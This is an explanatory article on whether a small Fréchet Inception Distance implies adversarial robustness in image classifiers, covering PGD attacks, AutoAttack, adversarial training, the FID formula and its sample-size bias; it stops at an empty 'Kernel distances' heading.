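# Does a small Fréchet Inception Distance imply adversarial robustness in image models?

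## What does the question ask?

A small Fréchet Inception Distance does not imply that an image classifier is adversarially robust. In some settings, mainly when researchers add generated images to a classifier's training data, a lower distance tends to go with higher robustness and is a useful but imperfect guide to it.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are on average, once a pretrained neural network has turned each image into a list of features. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when somebody alters each image slightly, in the most damaging way available. FID is therefore a property of two image sets, while robustness is a property of a classifier. People connect the two because an attacked image looks almost the same as the original, and a low FID means that the network produces similar features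 for both image sets. A low FID can then be mistaken for evidence that the attack has done little.

### Images, norm balls and attacks

A neural network receives an image as a vector, or list of numbers. Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255.

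A norm measures the size of an alteration. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm ball of radius ε around an image contains every image that differs from it by at most ε in the chosen norm. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) uses the customary values of ε for CIFAR-10, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255, or about 0.5, in ℓ2.

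These two balls have quite different shapes. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker may move all 3,072 values by up to eight brightness steps each. The Euclidean length of such a change can reach 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, the attacker may change one value by half its range or move every value by about 2.3 steps.

The radius is a convention, chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Some researchers think it is too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors almost always spot the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate from a small test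 with human viewers that roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label.

An attack is a search through the ball for an image that the network gets wrong. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of their work. For the ℓ∞ ball one step is

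$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only that direction, moves every value by the step size $\alpha$, and then applies $\Pi$, which puts any value that has left the ball back on its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 during training and twenty in their hardest test. The attacker needs full access to the network to compute its gradients.

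### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that it labels correctly under *every* allowed change. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. When the allowed changes form a norm ball, the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers therefore attack each test image and report the share that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might have caused more errors, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods prove lower bounds, but these are often well below the true value.

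A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant can make the attack useless and the network look robust without changing any of the network's decisions.

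Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which queries the network up to 5,000 times per image and uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it remains the usual one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it widely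 regarded as the most reliable benchmark, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies it at 8/255 to the full CIFAR-10 test set.

Clean accuracy is a very poor predictor of robust accuracy. RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, includes an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 robust models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ list for CIFAR-10 average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

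RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions such as noise and blur. These corruptions are not chosen to fool the network, and the score is an average over their kinds and severities. This average measures something different from a classifier's behaviour at the worst point of a ball, and the difference matters for FID, which is built from averages.

### Adversarial training

Standard training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the objective. For $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues pose comes down to

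$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that the attacker makes to image $i$ and $\varepsilon$ the radius of the norm ball. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the network as it currently stands, updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, and then attacks the next batch afresh. The repeated attacks are expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues put one training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the cost of an ordinary one.

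Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing. A straight line separates two classes of points but cuts through the squares (ℓ∞ balls in two dimensions) around some of them. A boundary that avoids every square has to curve, which requires a network with more capacity. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. RobustBench lists the method at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

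Changing the boundary in that drawing doesn't move the points, so no statistic of the points alone could show which boundary the classifier has.

### What FID is for

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to judge generators, models that produce new images resembling a training set. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network pretrained to classify photographs, and kept its internal features instead of its predicted labels. FID compares the mean and covariance of the two sets of features, and a lower value means a closer match. They also added noise, blur, black rectangles and other disturbances to photographs of faces, and FID rose as the disturbances grew stronger. None of these disturbances was designed to fool a network, and they used Inception-v3 only to compare images, without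 testing any classifier.

FID and robust accuracy are calculated from different inputs. FID takes only two sets of images, while robust accuracy takes a classifier, a labelled test set and a norm ball. Both calculations involve averaging over images, but only robust accuracy requires first searching the norm ball around each test image for the worst point.

FID also doesn't take into account which image in one set corresponds to which image in the other. If each image in one set is an altered copy of an image in the other, shuffling either set leaves FID unchanged, but a limit such as "differs from this image by at most 8/255" only makes sense when each copy is matched to its original. Two sets can have nearly the same mean and covariance even if every image has changed, and a classifier has to label each image individually.

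### Three pairs of image sets

FID compares two sets of images, so a claim that low FID goes with robustness is incomplete unless it names both sets. People use three different pairs and often confuse them.

FID can compare clean test images with attacked versions of the same images. It then measures how much the attack changes the images on average, as represented by the feature extractor. A subtle attack could produce a low value and still fool the classifier every time. The classifier influences the value somewhat, because the attacker uses its gradients to compute the changes. But the calculation does not include the classifier's predictions, so FID cannot distinguish an attacked image that fooled the classifier from one that did not.

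FID can also compare real training images with synthetic ones. Gowal and colleagues train a generator on the CIFAR-10 training set, sample new images from it, label them with an ordinary classifier, and run adversarial training on the real and synthetic images together. Here FID measures the quality of the synthetic images before any robust classifier has been trained. A link between low FID and robustness is most plausible in this setting, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and more realistic synthetic images should help more. Bartoldson and colleagues include FID in a formula that predicts a network's loss under attack.

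In the remaining case, the generator is used as a defence. The classifier's owner passes every incoming image through a generator before classifying it, to try to remove the attack. This is called purification. *NADD* (2026) compares a method of this kind with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, in both norms. FID between real images and the generator's output measures how realistic that output is. Realistic pictures of the wrong animals would score well on FID without improving robust accuracy.

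Another difficulty with purification is that an attacker who knows about the generator can attack it and the classifier together. Gowal and colleagues note that such adaptive attacks broke Defense-GAN, an early purification defence. These defences are hard enough to measure properly that RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers and those that run an optimisation loop on each input, which rules out many purification methods.

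An FID of 2 would therefore indicate a faint attack for one pair, a good source of training data for another, and a generator with lifelike output for the third. Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others.

### Determining, bounding and correlating

Claims about FID and robustness also differ in strength. The strongest is that FID determines robustness, at least in the sense that a small enough FID guarantees high robust accuracy for any classifier. The figures above provide a counterexample, which is enough to refute this claim. If the "synthetic" training set is the real CIFAR-10 training set, its FID to the real images is exactly zero. Standard training on those images gives a network with 0.00% robust accuracy, while adversarial training on them with Mądry and colleagues' method gives 44.04%. The networks differ somewhat in size, but the gap cannot come from the images,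 which are the same for both.

A weaker claim is that FID *bounds* robustness. For instance, a classifier's error under attack might exceed its clean error by at most some constant times the FID. Classifiers with equal FID could then still differ in robustness, but only within that limit. The same example contradicts this particular inequality. At FID zero, the inequality implies that the standard network's error under attack is no higher than its clean error of 5.22%, but its actual error under attack is 100%.

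A valid bound must depend on some property of the classifier or its training. Gowal and colleagues cite one for classifiers trained to minimise the loss under attack. Under mild assumptions, the Wasserstein distance between the original data and an imitation limits how much worse these classifiers do when trained on the imitation. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. FID is related to the Wasserstein distance but not the same, so a theorem about Wasserstein distance does not automatically hold for FID.

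The weakest claim is that FID *correlates* with robustness, meaning that across some collection of generators, those with lower FID tend to yield classifiers with higher robust accuracy. One exception does not refute this, but the correlation may weaken or reverse for other generators, training recipes, network sizes or ranges of FID. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues is a claim of this kind. It has separate terms for network size and number of images, and they fitted it only to adversarially trained networks, so it does not predict the robustness of networks with standard training.

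## What does FID measure, and what does a small value establish?

FID discards most of the information about the images, which limits what the score could reveal about robustness. Two image sets whose features have the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero, however much they differ otherwise.

### From two sets of images to one number

Inception-v3 learned its features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes. The network takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the program first resizes each image. A CIFAR-10 photograph ends up with more than eighty times as many pixels but no more detail. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) resizes CIFAR-10 images this way and also rescales their pixel values in the usual way for ImageNet.

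The image then passes through the network as far as the last pooling layer, which receives 2,048 coarse grids. Each grid shows where in the image a learned pattern appears and how strongly. The pooling layer averages each grid over all its positions, leaving one number per pattern and no direct record of where the pattern was.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector of 2,048 features of image $x$. For a set of $n$ images, the program computes the mean and the covariance matrix:

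$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\phi(x_i)-\mu\right)\left(\phi(x_i)-\mu\right)^{\top}$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each feature. The other entries show how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Since the matrix is symmetric, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and these, together with the 2,048 averages, are all that FID retains of an image set. With $\mu_1, \Sigma_1$ for one set and $\mu_2, \Sigma_2$ for the other,

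$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $\Sigma_1\Sigma_2$. Heusel and colleagues computed the mean and covariance for real images from all the training images. Most later work does the same, but *Model-Centric Diagnostics* uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so two papers that report an "FID on CIFAR-10" may be using different sets of real images.

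### Why the formula is a distance

The formula is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, one with mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$ and the other with $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and takes the square root at the end. To find it, pair each point $X$ of one distribution with a point $Y$ of the other, in such a way that the pairing uses up both distributions exactly. The average squared distance between partners is

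$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2C\right)$$

where $C$ is the covariance between $X$ and $Y$. The means and the two covariance matrices are fixed, so the choice of pairing affects only $C$. The cheapest pairing is the one with the largest $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$. No pairing can push this above $\mathrm{Tr}\left((\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$, and for two Gaussians a linear map from $X$ to $Y$ reaches that limit. Substituting it gives the FID formula, which Dowson and Landau published in 1982. For features that do not follow a Gaussian, the formula is only a lower limit on the squared distance.

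FID keeps the square, so a fall from 4 to 1 halves the distance. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations.

The averages of the two sets along any direction in feature space differ by at most the square root of the FID, and so do their standard deviations. A direction here is any weighted sum of the 2,048 features whose squared weights add up to one. A generator with a very low FID therefore cannot have a large error in its average output, and it cannot lack most of the variation that real images show in some direction.

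### Why Heusel and colleagues proposed it

Heusel and colleagues wanted to improve on the Inception Score, an earlier measure that also relies on Inception-v3 but uses its predicted labels:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula, $p(y|x)$ is the set of class probabilities for one generated image, and $p(y)$ is their average over all generated images. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

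The objection to the Inception Score was that its formula does not use real images. A set with one confidently classified picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes gets the highest possible score. A generator trained on photographs of faces could therefore get that score by repeating those thousand pictures.

To compare generated images with real ones, Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same if the averages of all functions in a sufficiently rich family agree. They used polynomials of the Inception features as the family. For practical reasons, they kept only those of degree one and two, which give the mean and covariance, but they did not argue that higher degrees are unimportant. They then assumed the features follow a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest assumptions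 beyond those two.

Their disturbance tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They computed the reference mean and covariance from the whole collection, drew 50,000 of its images at random and disturbed these at three increasing strengths:

- They mixed in 25%, 50% or 75% random noise.
- They blurred the images with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 1, 2 or 4.
- They placed five black rectangles of growing size at random positions.
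- They twisted part of each image into a swirl.
- They turned 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white.
- They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs.

Heusel and colleagues also converted the Inception Score into a distance. This distance should have risen at every step, as FID did, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or even fell.

All of these disturbances are coarse. The weakest noise setting can change a pixel value by up to 64 brightness steps, eight times the limit for the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10. The weakest replacement setting changes a quarter of the images. The tests are good evidence that FID detects damage on this scale, but they include no very faint changes and none limited to a few images.

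### Three worked examples

Suppose that the network produced only one feature, so that each image is a single number.

In the simplest case, each image is represented by a single feature. If that feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one set of images, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2 in the other, the FID is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$. The first term comes from the difference in means and the second from the difference in standard deviations. If the feature is Gaussian in both sets, the FID accounts for every difference between the two distributions, because a Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and standard deviation.

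Now suppose one set contains the results of a fair coin that gives −1 or +1, and the other follows a standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is exactly 0. Yet the coin never produces a value near 0, where the normal distribution is densest. The fourth moment (the average of the fourth power) is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal, but FID does not include it. The true squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is about 0.40.

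A classifier that answers "cat" whenever the number exceeds 0.9 would give that answer for 50% of the coin results and about 18% of the normal values. The mean and variance do not determine what share of images lies beyond such a threshold.

In a final example, the set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one image in a thousand moves by ten standard deviations. The mean shifts by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the FID. The variance rises to about 1.1 and the standard deviation to about 1.049, which adds about 0.0024. The total is only about 0.0025, although the moved images lie far outside anything in the original set. When the share of images that move is small, FID is roughly proportional to the square of that share, so halving the number of moved images cuts the FID to about a quarter.

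Rare images also have little effect on accuracy. One in a thousand is ten images in the CIFAR-10 test set, and misclassifying all ten lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The greater difficulty for inferring robustness is that moving *every* image by a twentieth of a standard deviation also gives an FID of 0.0025. Any number of images could then cross a classifier's boundary, depending on how many were close to it, so the same FID is compatible with ten changed predictions or thousands.

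### What a small value leaves open

The coin example extends to all 2,048 features. *What FID Hides* (2026) constructs feature vectors that fall into two clusters but have exactly the mean and covariance of a sample of CIFAR-10 images. Their FID to that sample is 0.0030. A second sample of real CIFAR-10 images, which should match better, has an FID of 19.51. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding values are 0.0024 and 25.87.

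In another comparison in the same work, vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 features have an FID of 1.157, while held-out real photographs have an FID of 2.517. The random vectors do not come from images, yet by FID they are closer to real photographs than other real photographs are. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that FID computed from a limited sample is biased, so the gap between the two scores for real photographs, 2.517 and 19.51, is probably due to different numbers of images.

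Both constructions work because reducing features to a mean and covariance loses information. Reducing an image to features also loses information. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and its feature vector has 2,048, so different images can share the same features. The reduction is far greater for larger images. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) started with random noise images and adjusted each one until its Inception features resembled those of a real ImageNet photograph. The results still look like noise to a person, but their FID to ImageNet is 1.05. Refining the Gaussian assumption would not fix this, because even a perfect comparison of the features would leave out whatever the features do not encode.

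FID also doesn't take labels as input, so nothing in the formula connects an image to its class. The mix of classes still affects the value, because a set with too many frogs has different average features from a balanced one.

A small FID also does not rule out copying, because a generator that had memorised its training images would score close to zero against them. Alfarra and colleagues list this failure to detect overfitting among the earlier criticisms of FID.

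### Typical values

Whether an FID counts as small depends on the data set and the state of the art. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues reached 24.8 on CIFAR-10 with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues lowered this to 1.30 in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) and claimed a record. They started from a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many steps, and fine-tuned it to assign more probability to real images and less to images generated by an earlier copy of itself.

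*An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation* (Xu and Wang, 2026) compares its generator, FiST, with about twenty others on 256×256 ImageNet images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest FID and, as a reference point, the FID between ImageNet's 50,000 real validation images and its training images.

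| Real data | Images compared with it | FID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GAN, 2017 | 24.8 | Heusel and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN, a later GAN | 8.26 | Chong and Forsyth |
| CIFAR-10 | held-out real images | 2.517 | *What FID Hides* |
| CIFAR-10 | diffusion model before fine-tuning | 1.79 | Zheng and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | the same model after fine-tuning, 2025 | 1.30 | Zheng and colleagues |
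| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | DiT, a diffusion model, 2023 | 2.27 | Xu and Wang |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | real validation images | 1.68 | Yang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | FiST, 2026 | 1.11 | Xu and Wang |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | GenFirst, 2026 | 0.97 | Xu and Wang |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | generator trained directly on FID, 2026 | 0.72 | Yang and colleagues |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little. Xu and Wang list the published figure of 1.12 for a generator called REPA-E, but Yang and colleagues measured 1.17 when they generated new images with it. The CIFAR-10 values of 1.30 for generated images and 2.517 for real ones also come from different set-ups, so they don't establish that the generator scores better than real photographs.

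Yang and colleagues computed FID for ImageNet's validation images and for the generators in the same way, using 50,000 images each. The validation images scored 1.68, and several generators scored well below that. This is possible because the validation images are a separate collection whose mean and covariance differ a little from those of the training images, so a generator can match the training values more closely than new photographs do.

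Yang and colleagues used FID as the training objective. A stable FID value requires tens of thousands of images, far more than fit into one training step, so they kept running averages of the features over many steps and adjusted the generator using only the latest 1,024 images. During this stage, the generator received only the mean and covariance of the real images' features, not the images themselves. The FID of one small generator fell from 3.31 to 0.81, and larger ones reached 0.72.

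The pictures improved, but the version with the lowest FID was not the best-looking. Versions trained to match the features of more recent networks had better object structure but a much higher FID. Yang and colleagues also asked people to choose between generated and real pictures. The most successful generator in this test had an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the validation images, yet people still preferred the real photographs more often. The noise images of Alfarra and colleagues, with an FID of 1.05, would rank between GenFirst and FiST. This comparison favors the noise images because each one imitates the features of a particular reference photograph.

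A lower FID can also come from greater variety rather than better individual pictures, and the FID alone does not show which has changed. Xu and Wang also report precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, which is the share of real images that the generator's output covers. From DiT to FiST, the FID fell from 2.27 to 1.11 and recall rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but precision fell from 0.83 to 0.76. The lower precision is not necessarily a defect, since Yang and colleagues measured a precision of only 0.75 for the real validation images.

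Images can also have small flaws when FID is low. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models Against Multistep Diffusion* (2026) reports that single-step generators can have a competitive FID and still produce faults in fine structures, object boundaries and textures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two text-to-image models, often produced more coherent images despite a worse FID. This evidence is weaker than the preference test because it rests on a visual comparison of examples from a few classes. These two models were also trained on different data, and part of their worse FID may reflect a different image style.

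## How does the number of images change FID?

The same generator gets a lower FID when researchers generate more images, and its FID is still too high at the usual 50,000. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put the excess at about 0.6 for seven ImageNet generators, more than the gap between many of the leading generators.

### Why small samples raise FID

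A perfect generator, whose images follow the same distribution as the real ones, would have a true FID of zero. But the mean and covariance of any finite set of its images differ a little from the true values by chance. FID cannot be negative, so these differences can only push it above zero.

Most of the bias comes from estimating the covariance, because it has so many entries. For $d$ independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and $n$ images, chance errors in the mean add $d/n$ to the FID on average, and errors in the covariance add about $d(d+1)/(4n)$. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, these are about 0.04 and 21. The bias is much smaller for real Inception features because most have a variance below 1 and many are correlated.

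For an imperfect generator, a chance error can also make the estimated covariance closer to that of the real images. The FID is still biased upward because its formula is convex in the mean and covariance, so an error in one direction raises the FID by more than the opposite error lowers it. This holds whether or not the features are Gaussian.

The features of $n$ images can vary in at most $n-1$ independent directions. With 500 images, the estimated covariance therefore shows no variation in at least 1,549 of the 2,048 directions, even if the generator's output varies in all of them. This missing variation inflates FID. With fewer than 2,049 images, the covariance matrix is singular (it has no inverse), but the program still returns a number because the FID formula doesn't need an inverse.

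### Why the bias can change a ranking

Chong and Forsyth derived how the bias depends on the number of generated images, $N$. They treat FID as a smooth function $G$ of averages over images. Write such an average as $I+\xi$, where $I$ is the true value and $\xi$ the chance error. Then

$$G(I+\xi) \approx G(I) + \xi\, G'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2 G''(I)$$

The error $\xi$ averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. Its square averages to $C/N$, where $C$ is the variance of the quantity being averaged. The expected FID is therefore

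$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the value for unlimited images and $K$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}C\,G''(I)$. Doubling the number of images halves the bias. But $K$ depends on how the generator's images vary, so two generators can have different biases at the same $N$.

In an invented example, generator A has an FID of $5 + 20{,}000/N$ with $N$ images, and generator B has $4.5 + 25{,}000/N$. With 5,000 images, A looks better, scoring 9.0 to B's 9.5. With 10,000 images, they tie at 7.0. With 50,000 images, B looks better, scoring 5.0 to A's 5.4. B has the lower true FID (4.5 versus 5), so a comparison at 5,000 images picks the wrong generator even though it uses the same number of images for both.

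Chong and Forsyth trained two DCGANs, an early type of GAN, with identical architectures and found that their order reversed as $N$ changed. They also found very different values of $K$ for several other generators, but those imitated different data sets, so nobody would have ranked them against each other. Chen and colleagues report that Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial example with 2,048 exactly Gaussian features, in which FID from 50,000 samples consistently puts the distributions in the wrong order.

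### Extrapolating to unlimited images

If FID is linear in $1/N$, two measurements are enough to find its true value, which is the value at $1/N = 0$. Generator A has an FID of 9.0 at $1/N = 0.0002$ and 7.0 at $1/N = 0.0001$, so extending the line to $1/N = 0$ gives 5.0. The same calculation for B gives 4.5.

Chong and Forsyth generated 50,000 images and computed FID on 15 subsets, with sizes evenly spaced from 5,000 upwards. They then fitted a line against $1/N$ and took its value at zero as the estimate of FID for unlimited images. They could not generate unlimited images to check this estimate directly, so they used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000 and compared the prediction with the measured value. Over 50 repetitions, the predictions were close to the measured value and varied little.

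They also measured how much ordinary FID varies from one draw of 50,000 images to the next. Over 50 draws, the average was 14.61 for a DCGAN, and 9.94 and 4.33 for two later GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06. The scatter is small because every draw has nearly the same bias. Ten draws that agree to within 0.1 can therefore all be too high by 0.5, and averaging them doesn't remove that error.

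A generator turns random numbers into images. Chong and Forsyth reduced the scatter in their FID estimates by spacing these numbers more evenly with a Sobol sequence. For the DCGAN, the standard deviation fell from 0.058 to 0.044. The average fell only from 14.61 to 14.58, so this method can aid extrapolation but not replace it.

### How many images are enough?

Chen and colleagues prove how large the bias can get. They assume that the features are Gaussian, that the reference mean and covariance are known exactly, that no direction has a variance above 1 and that the two means are at most 1 apart. For $n$ generated images and $d$ features, the usual estimate then satisfies

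$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_n]-\mathrm{FID}\right| = O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{n}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{FID}_n] = O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d^2}{n^2}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times". They also construct a case in which the bias really is of this size. With 2,048 features, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million, so 50,000 images are only about 1% of it. When $n$ is this far below $d^2$, the bias can be much larger than the random scatter. This is a worst case, and the bias for actual generators may be far smaller.

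Straight-line extrapolation removes the $1/n$ term but leaves an error of up to about $d^3/n^2$. Chen and colleagues show that this error can be large. With 5,000 Gaussian features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, the usual estimate averaged 37.86, while extrapolation overcorrected to −9.13, which is impossible for a squared distance.

One of their remedies is higher-order extrapolation, which fits a curve with terms in $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and so on. In the same test, a second-order curve gave 6.92 and a third-order curve gave 4.75. For real images, they also weight larger subsets more heavily in the fit, because FID varies less on them.

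The paper's other method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), avoids curve fitting. It makes a rough estimate of the covariance from some of the images, then expands the FID formula as a series of corrections around that estimate. Each correction multiplies several covariance errors. RTD estimates each factor from a separate batch of images, so that the chance errors are independent and average out. RTD's error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the Gaussian test, RTD gave 4.90.

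Real features are not Gaussian, so Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on seven trained ImageNet generators, making 550,000 images with each. Since the true FID is unknown, they used the RTD estimate from 300,000 of the images in its place and measured how far estimates from smaller, separate sets were from that value. The table gives the average error.

| Images | Usual FID | Straight-line extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation | RTD |
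|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| 40,000 | 0.804 | 0.141 | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

They recommend RTD at 50,000 images, and second-order extrapolation at 10,000 when generating more is impractical. RTD fails badly at 10,000, probably because its rough covariance estimate needs many more images than there are features. At 50,000 images, RTD had the smallest error both against the stand-in value produced with RTD, which might seem to favour it, and against one from straight-line extrapolation. The calculations take at most two seconds on average, which is negligible next to the time needed to generate the images.

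The errors of the usual FID follow the $K/N$ rule fairly well. Multiplying each error by its number of images gives a $K$ of about 36,000 at the top of the table and 31,000 at the bottom. At 50,000 images, the error varied little between the seven generators, with a standard deviation of 0.027. Comparing strong generators of the same data set at equal $N$ should therefore usually rank them wrongly only when their true FIDs are within a few hundredths of each other. Chong and Forsyth conclude that comparisons at a fixed $N$ are never reliable, which looks too strong for this case.

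The bias does matter when interpreting absolute FID values. Yang and colleagues trained a generator directly on FID, and it scored 0.72. If the bias was similar for that generator, a perfect one would have scored about 0.6, which is only slightly lower.

### When only a few hundred images exist

Extrapolation needs a reasonable number of images to start from. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, generated chest X-rays for patient groups defined by age, sex and race. Some groups had fewer than 100 real images. They computed FID with a network that was pretrained on medical images and also produces 2,048 features.

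To isolate the effect of sample size, they took groups with plenty of images and discarded some at random. FID was 12.3% higher at 150 images and 25.1% higher at 60 than it was at 600. Extrapolating from 150 images to estimate the full-sample value closed only 36% of the gap and left the FID too high by 0.73. The extrapolation used a straight line in $1/n$, which no longer fits at these sizes. Near the groups' actual sizes, FID changed about three times as steeply with $1/n$ as the fitted line did.

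Correcting FID for the number of generated images did not change the ranking of generators in any of the 42 groups that Ibrahim and colleagues could test. Each group compared several versions of their generator and its competitors at the same sample size. The bias was nearly the same for every generator, so it largely cancelled in the comparison. This agrees with the ImageNet results, although both studies compared generators of similar quality.

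### Kernel distances

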